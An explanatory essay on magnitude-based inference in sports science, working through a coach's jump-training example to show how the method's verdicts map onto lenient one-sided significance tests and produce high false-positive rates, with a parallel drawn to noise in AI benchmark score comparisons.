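# Magnitude-based inference in sports science and false gains in AI benchmark comparisons

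## Samples, chance and the two kinds of error

Magnitude-based inference (MBI) is a statistical method for small studies in sports science. *Making Meaningful Inferences About Magnitudes* (Batterham and Hopkins, 2005) proposed it as an alternative to the usual significance test. According to *Systematic review of the use of "magnitude-based inference"* (Lohse, Sainani and colleagues, 2020), hundreds of papers have since used it to call the effect of a training method "possibly", "likely" or "very likely" beneficial. Statisticians found that researchers who apply the method in the usual way often report effects that do not exist. AI developers have a similar problem when one model scores a few points higher than another on a test. Some machine learning methods share MBI's arithmetic, but many reports of test scores contain no statistical inference, so it is an open question whether the two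 fields make the same mistake.

In one invented case, a coach tests a new form of jump training. Ten athletes follow it for eight weeks while ten others keep to their old routine, and the first group gains 3 cm more in jump height than the second. In another invented case, a company is choosing between two language models and gives both the same 400 questions. Model A gets 280 right (70%) and model B gets 292 (73%). The coach needs to know whether next season's athletes would gain too, and the company needs to know whether model B would still lead on the questions its customers ask.

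### How far an estimate can stray

With ten other athletes in each group, the difference would not have been exactly 3 cm. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. It depends on how much individuals vary and how many are measured. If athletes' gains have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 5 cm, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten is 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 2.2 cm. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many athletes.

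A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate (2.1 for groups this small), which for the coach gives −1.7 cm to 7.7 cm. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed such intervals in very many studies, and every assumption behind the calculation held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the procedure, and the coach's single interval either contains the true value or does not. Batterham and Hopkins more loosely call the interval "the likely range of the true value". Greenland and colleagues allow that reading only if the analyst adds assumptions about which effect sizes were plausible to begin with.

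The company's sample consists of questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, covers both multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Another language model often grades the open-ended ones. Evaluators may use these tests to compare models' capabilities or to judge how much a model could help with cyberattacks. The usual headline figure is accuracy, the share of questions the model got right.

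Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. Accuracy is then a sample proportion, like a party's share in an opinion poll, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. For model A that is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between A and B is larger, about 3.2 points, because both scores are uncertain, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from roughly −3 to +9 points. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows this interval, since models tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

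Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a smaller example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. The number correct has a standard deviation of 5, so chance could easily produce a gap of two, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. If answers vary between runs, this adds prediction noise to the data noise from the choice of questions.

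People write or collect benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random, much as the coach's twenty athletes are whoever belonged to the club and agreed to take part. How much this matters depends on what the user of the score wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of questions like them). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang gives the example of a driving theory exam with a published question set, where only the specific questions count. A company choosing a model for its customers needs generalized accuracy.

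### P-values, false positives and false negatives

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the new jump training had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. For the coach's 3 cm difference, p is about 0.20, so under those conditions about one study in five would show a gap at least that big. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

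The p-value depends on the standard error as well as on the effect. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both find a difference of 3 units. With a standard error of 2 the p-value is 0.13, and with a standard error of 1 it is 0.003. A reader who looks only for significance would count the first trial as a failure and the second as a success, even though both found the same difference.

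Significance testing as most researchers practise it mixes two older ideas, as Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, recount. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to weigh the evidence in a particular experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule whose errors would stay within known limits over many uses, and their framework distinguishes two kinds of error:

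- A type I error is a false positive: declaring an effect that does not exist. With a threshold of 0.05, about five in every 100 studies of worthless training methods would come out significant. In discussions of MBI the term also covers declaring a substantial effect when the true one is too small to matter.
- A type II error is a false negative: failing to declare an effect that does exist. Power is the probability of avoiding one. A study with 80% power misses a real effect of the specified size one time in five.

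The analyst chooses that "specified size", called the smallest important effect, as the smallest true difference that would matter in practice. For team sports, *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* (Bernards, Sato and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual choice as 0.2 of the standard deviation between athletes, which would be 1 cm for the coach. For individual sports, it cites simulations in which an improvement of 0.3 of the typical variation in performance brought a top athlete one extra medal in every ten races.

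Detecting effects this small requires large samples. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) lists the sample sizes needed for 80% power at a 5% type I error rate: 393 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, 64 for 0.5 and 26 for 0.8. With ten people per group, the power to detect a difference of 0.2 is about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a positive result when a method has no effect, and a test would miss even a difference of 0.8 three times in five. Cohen noted that the conventional targets reflect a choice to accept a risk of a miss four times as high as the risk of a false alarm.

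The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. Miller calculates that detecting a true gap of 3 points at Cohen's error rates takes about 969 questions, assuming no randomness in the models' answers. With 400 questions, the smallest reliably detectable gap under his formula is 4.7 points, well above model B's lead. Even on a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap is frequently within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for such calculations.

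### Nonsignificant is not zero, and significant is not large

The coach cannot conclude from a p-value of 0.20 that the training does not work. The interval from −1.7 to 7.7 cm includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 7 cm, seven times the smallest important effect. As Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. To argue that an effect is absent or negligible, the coach would need something like an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. Data from ten athletes per group will almost never exclude them all.

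Several nonsignificant studies can together provide evidence for an effect. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies each have p = 0.10, and a standard formula for combining them gives p = 0.01. How nonsignificant results are presented also affects how people read them. In one set of surveys that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, 39% of students took a nonsignificant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

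If the coach had 1,000 athletes per group and found a difference of 0.5 cm, the standard error would shrink to 0.22 cm and p would be about 0.025, so the result would be significant. But the whole confidence interval, from 0.06 to 0.94 cm, would lie below the 1 cm that matters. The American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), state that significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that decisions should not rest only on whether p passes a threshold.

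Batterham and Hopkins went further, arguing that no effect in nature is exactly zero, so testing for zero is pointless and researchers should ask how big the effect is. *Distinguishing Between Statistical Significance and Practical/Clinical Meaningfulness Using Statistical Inference* (*Sports Medicine*, 2014) made a similar complaint and recommended MBI as the pragmatic alternative. The complaint about effect size is fair, and many statisticians share it, but it doesn't explain how a study of twenty people could measure a small effect with any precision.

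### From data to the probability of a hypothesis

The coach would most like to know the probability that the training works, given the result. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the training does nothing, so neither it nor one minus it is that probability. Bayes' rule does give the probability of a hypothesis H given data D: P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D). This probability is called the posterior, and calculating it requires the prior, P(H), which is the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in. Suppose that only ten of every 100 new training methods work. Studies with 80% power would flag eight of those ten, and at the 5% threshold they would also flag four or five of the 90 that do not work, so more than a third of the significant results would be false. With 20% power, about two thirds would be false at the same threshold. Experts also misinterpret significant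 results. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, and in one of them only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

### Why elite samples are small

Sports scientists often cannot recruit as many participants as Cohen's table requires. *Training-Induced Muscle Adaptations During Competitive Preparation in Elite Female Rowers* (2021) says of elite athletes that "there are only a few of them"; earlier training studies of elite rowers had 10 to 22 participants. *Dwarfs on the Shoulders of Giants* (Hecksteden, Forster and colleagues, 2022) adds that athletes are understandably reluctant to take on study duties that do nothing for their own performance. It also describes a "small *n*—small effects conundrum", in which tiny improvements decide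 results at the top level but require the most participants to detect. Benchmark developers can write more questions if they have the money, whereas a national rowing coach cannot produce more national-level rowers.

Small samples can leave a study with very low power. *Stronger hearts, weaker leaps?*, a 2025 study of 19 elite soccer players, reports 35% power to detect a medium-sized effect and says 55 players would be needed for 80%. A few dropouts can also change a borderline result. Bernards and colleagues note that a strength programme might show a significant effect with 12 athletes but not after two drop out.

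Scarcity doesn't fully explain the small samples, because studies of healthy people, who are not scarce, have them too. *Effects of Plyometric Jump Training on the Reactive Strength Index*, a 2023 review of 61 jump-training studies in healthy people of all ages, found that the most common group size was ten and the median was 11. Lohse and colleagues likewise found a median of ten per group in the MBI studies that compared groups, so the coach's experiment is typical of the field.

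If studies this weak all had 35% power, at most about 35% of them should reach significance, even if every method they tested worked. Yet the 2026 methods paper *Unifying to Advance Understanding* cites surveys of the field's journals in which 70 to 82% of papers reported a significant result, and a replication project in which fewer than 30% of studies replicated. The paper attributes the surplus of significant results partly to journals' preference for positive findings and partly to researchers trying several analyses and reporting the one that reached significance.

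Researchers can learn more from a small sample of athletes by adding outside knowledge through a prior. Hecksteden and colleagues tested whether cold baths help sprint recovery in seven players from the German fourth league, and built their prior from an earlier meta-analysis that suggested a benefit of around 5%. The prior made little difference to the group result but a large difference to the individual results. From the players' data alone, six of the seven confidence intervals for the first 5 m of the sprint included zero. With the prior, all seven Bayesian intervals indicated a benefit, although one player had consistently recovered worse after the cold bath. Hecksteden and colleagues acknowledge that, with few measurements per athlete, an informative prior can hide an athlete who truly responds differently.

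## How magnitude-based inference turns data into a verdict

Hecksteden and colleagues could calculate Bayesian intervals for their seven players because an earlier meta-analysis supplied a prior. The coach has only twenty athletes and a difference of 3 cm, with no meta-analysis to draw on. MBI still produces percentage chances of benefit and harm from the observed difference, its standard error and the smallest important effect. Batterham and Hopkins describe it as "essentially Bayesian" with a flat prior, which assumes that every size of effect was equally plausible before the study. The method appeared on the Sportscience website in December 2005, and Batterham and Hopkins republished it three months later in the *International Journal of Sports Physiology and Performance*.

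### The case against the significance test

Batterham and Hopkins call null-hypothesis testing a "deeply mysterious approach" whose p-values many researchers misread. They quote Jacob Cohen, who wrote in 1994 that significance testing "does not tell us what we want to know". They also don't treat the 0.05 threshold as binding, since Fisher offered it for convenience and, in their view, never meant it as an absolute rule. They worry that researchers who look only for significance will misjudge which effects matter.

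A trial of the banned hormone EPO in cyclists gives some support to this worry. The researchers concluded that EPO did not affect performance in a 45-minute test, although average power rose by 5.9 watts relative to placebo (p = 0.086). Hopkins (2020), in *Magnitude-Based Decisions as Hypothesis Tests*, calculated that this was a gain of 1.1%, and that 1.0% is enough to win an elite cyclist one extra medal in every ten races. His MBI verdict was "possibly positive", with a 54% chance of a gain that matters. He was right that the data did not support a conclusion of no effect, but the trial's own 95% confidence interval, from −0.9 to 12.7 watts, already showed that.

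Batterham and Hopkins thought confidence intervals alone were not enough, because a reader who only checks whether the interval includes zero is still doing a significance test. They wanted readers to compare the interval with three ranges of values: harmful, trivial and beneficial. They also preferred 90% intervals to the usual 95%, because a 90% interval leaves only a 5% chance beyond each end, which they regard as "very unlikely", and because it makes it harder for readers to reinterpret a study in terms of significance. A 90% interval also makes it easier to find effects, since it excludes zero whenever p is below 0.10 rather than 0.05.

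### Three chances and a label

The analyst first chooses the smallest important effect, δ. By default, effects below −δ count as harmful, and those between −δ and δ count as trivial. Batterham and Hopkins suggest using 0.2 standard deviations when nothing better is available, but a study of caffeine and sprinting that they quoted used a 0.8% change in sprint time. In response to the possible objection that the choice is subjective, they argue that a conventional sample-size calculation also needs a smallest important effect, and that researchers have an ethical duty to justify theirs.

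For the coach, δ is 1 cm, the observed difference d is 3 cm and the standard error SE is 2.24 cm. In units of the 5 cm standard deviation, these are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.447. The chances are then:

- chance of benefit = P(T > (δ − d)/SE)
- chance of harm = P(T < (−δ − d)/SE)
- chance of a trivial effect = whatever remains

T follows Student's t distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. The heavier tails allow for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few people. The chance of benefit is P(T > −0.89), or about 81%. The chance of harm is P(T < −1.79), or about 4.5%, which leaves about 15% for a trivial effect.

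The next step is to check whether the result is "unclear". In the version of MBI that most researchers use, a result is unclear if the chances of benefit and harm both exceed 5%. Equivalently, it is unclear if the 90% confidence interval reaches into both the harmful and the beneficial range. The coach's interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 cm. The result is clear because the interval stops just short of the harmful range, which starts at −1 cm.

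A result that is clear in this sense can still be trivial. The coach's interval includes zero and every trivial gain up to 1 cm. Batterham and Hopkins considered calling such an effect "not harmful", but thought this would leave readers wondering whether it was trivial or beneficial. They chose instead to give the effect the magnitude of the observed value. They reasoned that the true value is more likely to lie in that range than in either of the others, and that researchers tend to treat the observed value as the true one anyway. A positive verdict therefore requires the data to make harm unlikely, but not to rule out a trivial effect.

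The last step is to describe the probability in words. The scale below comes from Hopkins (2007), *A Spreadsheet for Deriving a Confidence Interval, Mechanistic Inference and Clinical Inference*. The 2005 paper had the same middle categories but put the outer boundaries at 1% and 99%. Some authors write "probably" for "likely" and "almost certainly" for "most likely".

| Calculated chance | Label |
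|---|---|
| above 99.5% | most likely |
| 95% to 99.5% | very likely |
| 75% to 95% | likely |
| 25% to 75% | possibly |
| 5% to 25% | unlikely |
| 0.5% to 5% | very unlikely |
| below 0.5% | most unlikely |

With an 81% chance of benefit, the coach's verdict is "likely beneficial". The ordinary two-sided p-value for the same data is about 0.20.

Small samples make some labels unreachable. With the coach's standard error, any gain below 2.9 cm is "unclear". At 2.9 cm the chance of benefit is already 79%, so the verdict is "likely beneficial", and the coach could never get the more modest "possibly beneficial". The p-value at 2.9 cm is about 0.21.

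Batterham and Hopkins suggest that papers with one or two outcomes print all three chances, for example 2/22/76% for harm, triviality and benefit. For papers with more outcomes, they recommend printing only the verbal labels, to keep the report readable. They reproduce a table from a study of resistance training in distance runners, where a 1.2% gain in 5 km speed, give or take 1.1%, is labelled "benefit likely". They thought that such labels, being "probabilistic rather than definitive", were free of type I and type II errors.

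In 2020 Hopkins conceded that the word "clear" may have led some researchers to drop the probability label and present effects as definite. He advised them to call an effect "clearly" beneficial only if it is at least "very likely" to be beneficial, a standard the coach's result would not meet.

### What the spreadsheets calculate

Researchers usually run MBI in Excel spreadsheets from the Sportscience website. They can enter their raw data or, in another spreadsheet, just the observed effect, its p-value and the smallest important effect. According to Lohse and colleagues, the developers never published the equations in formal notation. In *Magnitude-based inference* (2015), the Australian statisticians Welsh and Knight therefore treated the spreadsheets as the definition of the method. They downloaded one for comparing two groups and one for planning sample sizes, extracted the formulas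 from the cells, and rewrote them in the programming language R to confirm that they gave the same results as the spreadsheets.

The formulas turned out to match those of one-sided significance tests, which count surprising results in one direction only. Suppose the coach tests the hypothesis that the true gain is no more than 1 cm. The p-value, 0.19, is the probability of observing a gain of at least 3 cm if the true gain were exactly 1 cm. MBI's "chance of benefit" is one minus this p-value, or 0.81. Its "chance of harm" is also a p-value, the 0.045 probability of observing a gain of at least 3 cm if the true effect were a loss of 1 cm.

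Each label therefore corresponds to a significance threshold. Lohse and colleagues explain that "likely beneficial" means a one-sided test rejects the hypothesis of no worthwhile benefit at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.05. For "possibly beneficial" the threshold is 0.75. Hopkins now offers alternative wording for readers who prefer the language of tests, in which the data are "weakly" compatible with a "likely" effect and "ambiguously" compatible with a "possible" one. The calculation is the same under either wording, but the coach might well feel differently about a training method whose benefit was "weakly compatible" with the data than about one that was "likely beneficial".

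Welsh and Knight also traced how weak evidence comes to look stronger. The coach's two-sided p-value is 0.20. Counting only one direction halves it to 0.10. Measuring from a loss of 1 cm, rather than from zero, lowers it again to 0.045, just under the 5% limit on harm. The analyst's choice of smallest important effect can thus decide the verdict, as the coach's data show:

| Smallest important effect | Harm | Trivial | Benefit | Verdict |
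|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10% | 0% | 90% | unclear |
| 0.5 cm | 7% | 7% | 86% | unclear |
| 1 cm | 4.5% | 15% | 81% | likely beneficial |
| 2 cm | 2% | 31% | 67% | possibly beneficial |

A coach who cared about gains as small as half a centimetre would have to call the result unclear, but could report a likely benefit by counting only gains above 1 cm, even though the calculated chance of benefit is then lower. Welsh and Knight point out that raising this threshold, δ, lowers the chances of both benefit and harm, but that the fall in the chance of harm usually matters more because a positive verdict depends mainly on the harm limit.

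They ran the spreadsheet's example data, which compare 20 treated athletes with 20 controls. The 90% confidence interval for the treatment effect was −0.3 to 14 and the p-value was 0.12, which they judged weak evidence. With the default smallest important effect of 4.41, the spreadsheet gave a 72% chance of benefit and about a 1% chance of harm, and its verdict was "possibly" positive.

Welsh and Knight say that MBI's probabilities are "not directly related to the confidence interval". This seems too strong for the "unclear" rule, because checking the two 5% limits is the same as checking where the ends of the 90% interval fall. Their main conclusion does not depend on this claim. A procedure that sorts results into categories by comparing p-values with thresholds is a kind of hypothesis test, and it has error rates that anyone can simulate. Welsh and Knight recommend that sports scientists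 instead report confidence intervals or do a full Bayesian analysis with a prior they can justify.

Hopkins had long opposed hypothesis testing and preferred the Bayesian reading. By 2020, when the method had been renamed magnitude-based decisions, he accepted that it could also be written as a set of one-sided tests, and he published the thresholds himself. The two sides now largely agree on how the verdicts are calculated, but still disagree about what counts as an error and whether the thresholds are strict enough.

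### Clinical and non-clinical versions

The 2005 method treated benefit and harm alike. In 2007 Hopkins named this the mechanistic version, now usually called non-clinical, and added a clinical version for deciding whether to use a treatment. He reasoned that using a harmful treatment is a worse mistake than passing up a beneficial one, so the limits for benefit and harm should differ. By default, clinical MBI recommends a treatment only if the chance of benefit is above 25% and the risk of harm is below 0.5%. If the chance of benefit is high enough but the risk of harm is too high, the verdict is "unclear" and the spreadsheet displays an instruction to get more data.

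The coach's 4.5% risk of harm is nine times the clinical limit, so the result that was "likely beneficial" in the non-clinical version is unclear in the clinical one. With the same standard error, a clinical recommendation would require a measured gain of about 5.4 cm. Statistical significance would require 4.7 cm, so clinical MBI is stricter than a significance test for a study of this size. The non-clinical version requires 2.9 cm.

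Hopkins advised researchers to report the non-clinical verdict for every effect and to add the clinical verdict when the effect applies directly to health or performance. A new training method applies directly to performance, so a coach who followed this advice would have to report both "likely positive" and "unclear, get more data" for the same 3 cm effect.

The clinical version can also give the more favorable verdict. In Hopkins's example, an effect with a 30% chance of benefit and a 0.3% risk of harm is "possibly trivial" in the non-clinical version and "possibly beneficial" in the clinical one. Descriptions of the clinical version also differ slightly. Hopkins wrote that an effect with less than a 25% chance of benefit counts as trivial or harmful "depending on the observed value". In Welsh and Knight's reconstruction, any such effect counts as harmful if its risk of harm exceeds 0.5%.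 The choice between these descriptions makes a large difference to how often the method appears to go wrong.

Hopkins placed the clinical limits at existing boundaries on the label scale, and says he chose them partly because they lead to about the same sample size as a 90% confidence interval. He did not regard the 0.5% limit on the risk of harm as fixed. Using the example of a 3% gain in power with a p-value of 0.12, he suggested that an athlete would probably accept a 2% risk of harm for an 85% chance of benefit.

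Hopkins, Batterham and colleagues (2009), in *Progressive Statistics*, turned this idea into a rule for studies with too few or too many participants. The researcher divides the odds of benefit by the odds of harm and may recommend the treatment if the ratio is above 66, its value at the default limits of 25% for benefit and 0.5% for harm. In their example, an 80% chance of benefit and a 5% risk of harm give a ratio of 76. The coach's figures are similar and give a ratio of about 89, so the rule would let the coach adopt the training, which the standard clinical limits had left unclear. The rule is a sensible way to weigh gains against losses if the percentages really are chances of benefit and harm. It also relaxes the limit on harm most readily in small studies, where a large observed gain can occur by luck.

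### A third of the usual sample

Batterham and Hopkins wrote in 2005 that MBI studies need only about a third of the participants required for hypothesis testing. This claim was attractive to sports scientists who struggle to recruit twenty athletes. Hopkins explained the reasoning in *Estimating Sample Size for Magnitude-Based Inferences* (2006). He considered a sample large enough if the 90% confidence interval could not reach both harmful and beneficial values even when the observed effect was zero. The interval must then fit inside the trivial range, so 1.645 standard errors can be no larger than δ.

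In a comparison of two groups with n people each, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. Setting 1.645 × √(2/n) equal to 0.2 gives n = 2 × (1.645/0.2)², or about 136 per group. Cohen's figure for the same smallest effect was 393. Hopkins's other method gives almost the same answer as the first, using clinical limits that set the acceptable rate of using a harmful treatment at 0.5% and of failing to use a beneficial one at 25%.

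Welsh and Knight found that the spreadsheet's formula looks like the conventional sample-size formula with the effect δ replaced by 2δ, which divides the required sample by four. The spreadsheet's default error limits are somewhat stricter than the conventional ones and raise the number by about a third, so the final sample is about one third of the conventional size. The sample, they wrote, "is smaller because it is defined to be smaller". They also objected to treating the limits on harm and benefit as the type I and type II error rates of a single test, because the limits are thresholds for two separate tests.

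Welsh and Knight say that the spreadsheet gives no reason for the reduction. Hopkins had offered one in 2006, and he explained it fully in *Sample-size Estimation for Various Inferential Methods* (Hopkins, 2020). The smallest harmful and smallest beneficial effects are 2δ apart, and his sample is large enough to tell them apart. But this is easier than telling the smallest beneficial effect from zero. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, a conventional test with 136 people per group would detect it only about 38% of the time, compared with 80% for Cohen's 393 per group. MBI would call it "likely beneficial" or better in only about a quarter of studies. The objection therefore holds. The smaller sample makes "unclear" verdicts rare, but it cannot reliably detect the smallest effect that matters.

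Hopkins's later comparisons support this. His sample size matches that of a test for showing that an effect is larger than the smallest important one, if the true effect is three times that size. To show that an effect is trivial, a study would need four times his sample if the true effect were zero, and 16 times if it were half the smallest important effect. For two groups compared once, that means more than 500 or 2,000 people per group, respectively. Hopkins considers such numbers unrealistic and leaves the task to meta-analyses.

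The coach's ten athletes per group are far fewer than even 136. Designs that measure the same people before and after training can need fewer participants if the measurements are reliable, but Hopkins advised at least ten in each group regardless. He considered a sample below his own minimum ethically defensible if the true effect was likely to be large enough for a clear outcome. He also suggested studying successive groups of athletes until the outcome became clear, and wrote that the error and bias from stopping this way still needed investigation.

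## How often the verdicts are false positives

Suppose the new jump training has no effect, and the coach repeats the experiment many times with different athletes. Every verdict of "likely beneficial" or "likely harmful" would be a false positive. The rules of non-clinical MBI are precise enough that we can calculate how often that would happen.

### The cutoff in the coach's experiment

A verdict of "likely beneficial" needs at least a 75% chance of benefit and less than a 5% chance of harm. For two groups of ten, Student's t distribution has 75% of its area below 0.69 and 95% below 1.73. With d for the observed effect, δ for the smallest important effect and SE for the standard error, the two conditions become:

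- d > δ + 0.69 × SE
- d > −δ + 1.73 × SE

With the coach's figures (δ = 0.2 and SE = 0.447 standard deviations), the first condition requires an observed effect above 0.51 and the second requires one above 0.575. The second is stricter, so the cutoff is 0.575 standard deviations, or 2.9 cm, and the coach's results are "unclear" below it. This cutoff is 1.29 standard errors from zero, so if the training has no effect, chance alone will produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 21% of the time. A "likely" verdict in this experiment is therefore equivalent to declaring significance at a threshold of 0.21 instead of 0.05.

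Including "possibly beneficial" verdicts hardly changes the rate, because the condition on harm stays the same. Lohse and colleagues used formulas to calculate exact rates for this design of 21% for verdicts of "likely" or stronger and 22% for "possible" or stronger, and confirmed them by simulating 200,000 trials. The rates differ slightly because each study estimates its own standard error. When the athletes in a sample happen to be unusually alike, the estimate is low and a merely "possible" verdict can occur.

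Many experiments are less noisy than the coach's. If researchers test everyone before and after training and the two tests agree well, the changes vary less than the athletes do. For their base case, Lohse and colleagues assumed that the variance of the changes was 0.364 times the variance between athletes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82 between the two tests. The standard error with ten per group then falls from 0.447 to 0.27. The cutoff for "likely" becomes 0.2 + 0.69 × 0.27, or 0.39, because the condition on benefit is now the stricter one. For "possible", the condition on harm is still stricter, and the cutoff is −0.2 + 1.73 × 0.27, or 0.27. Chance alone produces a difference that exceeds the first cutoff about 17% of the time and the second about 33%. The exact figures are 16% and 35%.

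### Why a larger sample can raise the error rate

The less noisy design produces fewer false "likely" verdicts than the coach's but many more false "possible" ones. Adding participants has the same effect. With 20 people per group instead of ten, the standard error in the before-and-after design falls by less than a third, from 0.27 to 0.19. The cutoff for "possible" falls by more than half, from 0.27 to 0.12, because the formula subtracts 0.2 regardless of the standard error. Differences due to chance therefore exceed the cutoff more often, and the false positive rate rises to 52%.

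In a small, noisy study, many chance results are classed as "unclear" and so don't count as false positives. As the sample grows, fewer are classed as "unclear", but the data aren't yet precise enough to show that the effect is trivial, so false positives become more common. The rate of false "possible" verdicts in this design peaks at around 25 people per group. Beyond that, the requirement of a 25% chance of benefit is stricter than the "unclear" rule. Its cutoff rises towards 0.2 as the standard error shrinks, and the rate falls. False "likely" verdicts peak at smaller samples, around 14 per group in a design as noisy as the coach's.

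These peaks lie close to the sample sizes that sports scientists use. Half of the multi-group studies that Lohse and colleagues reviewed had 8 to 15 people per group. For groups of that size, they put the false positive rate at 12 to 22% for "likely" and 22 to 45% for "possible". The table gives their rates for a single test when the true effect is zero. A conventional test at the 0.05 threshold has a rate of 5% in every row.

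| Design | People per group | Limit on harm | "Possible" or stronger | "Likely" or stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, measured once | 10 | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Two groups, before and after | 10 | 5% | 35% | 16% |
| Two groups, before and after | 20 | 5% | 52% | 9% |
| One group, before and after | 14 | 5% | 48% | 6% |
| Two groups, before and after | 10 | 0.5% | 6% | 6% |

In the last row, the analyst lowers the limit on harm to 0.5%, the default in clinical MBI. The 1.73 in the second condition becomes 2.88, which raises the cutoff from 0.27 to 0.58. The new cutoff is a little over two standard errors from zero, about where a conventional test would put it. The two labels have the same rate because any effect above 0.58 is also above the cutoff for "likely".

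The stricter limit prevents fewer false positives in larger samples. With 50 people per group in the before-and-after design, roughly the number MBI's formula recommends, clinical MBI's limits on harm and benefit both put the cutoff at about 0.12 standard deviations. This is just under one standard error, so a treatment with no effect will pass it in the beneficial direction by chance about one time in six. Hopkins gives the maximum rate for a zero effect as 17%, so the recommended sample size is close to the one at which clinical MBI most often recommends a treatment that does nothing.

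In 2015, Welsh and Knight simulated 10,000 data sets resembling the spreadsheet's example, with 20 athletes per group and no true effect. Non-clinical MBI declared an effect in 54% of them, close to the 52% in the table because the ratio of noise to smallest important effect was nearly the same. Welsh and Knight also varied the smallest important effect. When it is zero, each direction has a 5% error rate, 10% in all. As it grows, the total error rate rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Welsh (2026), in *Additional Research Material*, animates the same process and describes MBI as "like using a standard test but at a very high level", meaning a very lenient significance threshold.

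Their 71% figure for clinical MBI is a less reliable guide. It consists of 6% false findings of benefit and 66% false findings of harm, which add up to 72% because of rounding. The harm figure is so large because of how their reconstruction of the spreadsheet defines a harmful verdict. Under Hopkins's description, many of these verdicts would only mean "do not use", which is the right advice about a treatment that does nothing.

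### One set of trials, several error rates

The developers of MBI published simulations of their own in 2016. Hopkins and Batterham, in *Error Rates, Decisive Outcomes and Publication Bias with Several Inferential Methods*, simulated 500,000 controlled trials for each of a range of true effects, with 10, 50 or 144 people per group. At 144 per group, a conventional test has 80% power to detect the smallest important effect. For a treatment with no effect and ten people per group, they reported the following numbers of false positives per 100 trials:

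- significance test: 5.0
- non-clinical MBI: 1.8
- clinical MBI: 2.9 false recommendations and 0.9 false findings of harm
- clinical MBI with the rule based on the odds of benefit and harm: 12.5

They concluded that MBI generally has lower rates of both types of error than significance testing and needs smaller samples. They also told researchers they could cite the article to justify choosing MBI over p-values.

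The trials with ten per group have the same design as the base case of Lohse and colleagues, including the correlation between the two tests and the width of the trivial range, so the rates of 1.8%, 16% and 35% describe the same kind of data. The rates differ because Hopkins and Batterham count a non-clinical verdict as a false positive only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies outside the trivial range, meaning the verdict is at least "very likely" in MBI's terms. They don't count verdicts of "possibly" or "likely" positive as errors.

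The next table compares the labels and the significance test on one scale for this design. The last column shows approximately how often each standard would detect a true benefit of 0.5 standard deviations, which is two and a half times the smallest important effect.

| What counts as a finding | Observed effect must exceed | False positives if the true effect is zero | Detections if the true effect is 0.5 |
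|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible" or stronger | 0.27 | 35% | about 80% |
| "Likely" or stronger | 0.39 | 16% | about 65% |
| p below 0.05 | 0.57 | 5% | about 40% |
| "Very likely" or stronger | 0.67 | 2% | about 27% |

Every step that improves detection also increases false positives. An ordinary test with its threshold relaxed to about 0.16 would perform much like the "likely" label. MBI gets no extra information from the ten athletes in each group. The claim that it both detects more and produces fewer false positives combines a false positive rate from the bottom row with a much more lenient way of counting misses.

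Sainani, in *The Problem with "Magnitude-based Inference"* (2018), reached a similar conclusion using the developers' own simulation code. She ran it over a range of effect sizes, sample sizes and smallest important effects, then again after correcting what she regarded as mistakes in their definitions of error. She also derived general equations for the error rates, which Lohse and colleagues later adapted. She found that, at the small to moderate sample sizes the developers call optimal, MBI has a lower type II error rate than a standard test but a type I rate two to six times as high. She also objected that MBI's type I rate depends on the sample size and the smallest important effect, whereas readers of a significance test know its type I rate in advance.

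Hopkins and Batterham (2018), in *The Vindication of Magnitude-Based Inference*, did not dispute her calculations of the clinical rates. They described their published figures as consistent with hers, but conceded that "arguably we presented them in a manner that favored MBI". They replied that most false positives in clinical MBI are labeled "possibly beneficial", so practitioners can see that the evidence is modest. The peak at the optimal sample size did not concern them, because they choose that size to control type II errors. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which verdicts to count as errors.

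### Can "possibly" or "likely" be wrong?

Hopkins and Batterham argue that a verdict of "likely positive" allows for the effect being trivial, so it isn't an error if the effect is trivial. Sainani called this reasoning "specious". Hopkins and Batterham replied by comparing a likely positive effect that has a 6% chance of being trivial with a significance test that gives p = 0.06. Nobody calls the second result a false positive, they wrote, because it isn't statistically significant.

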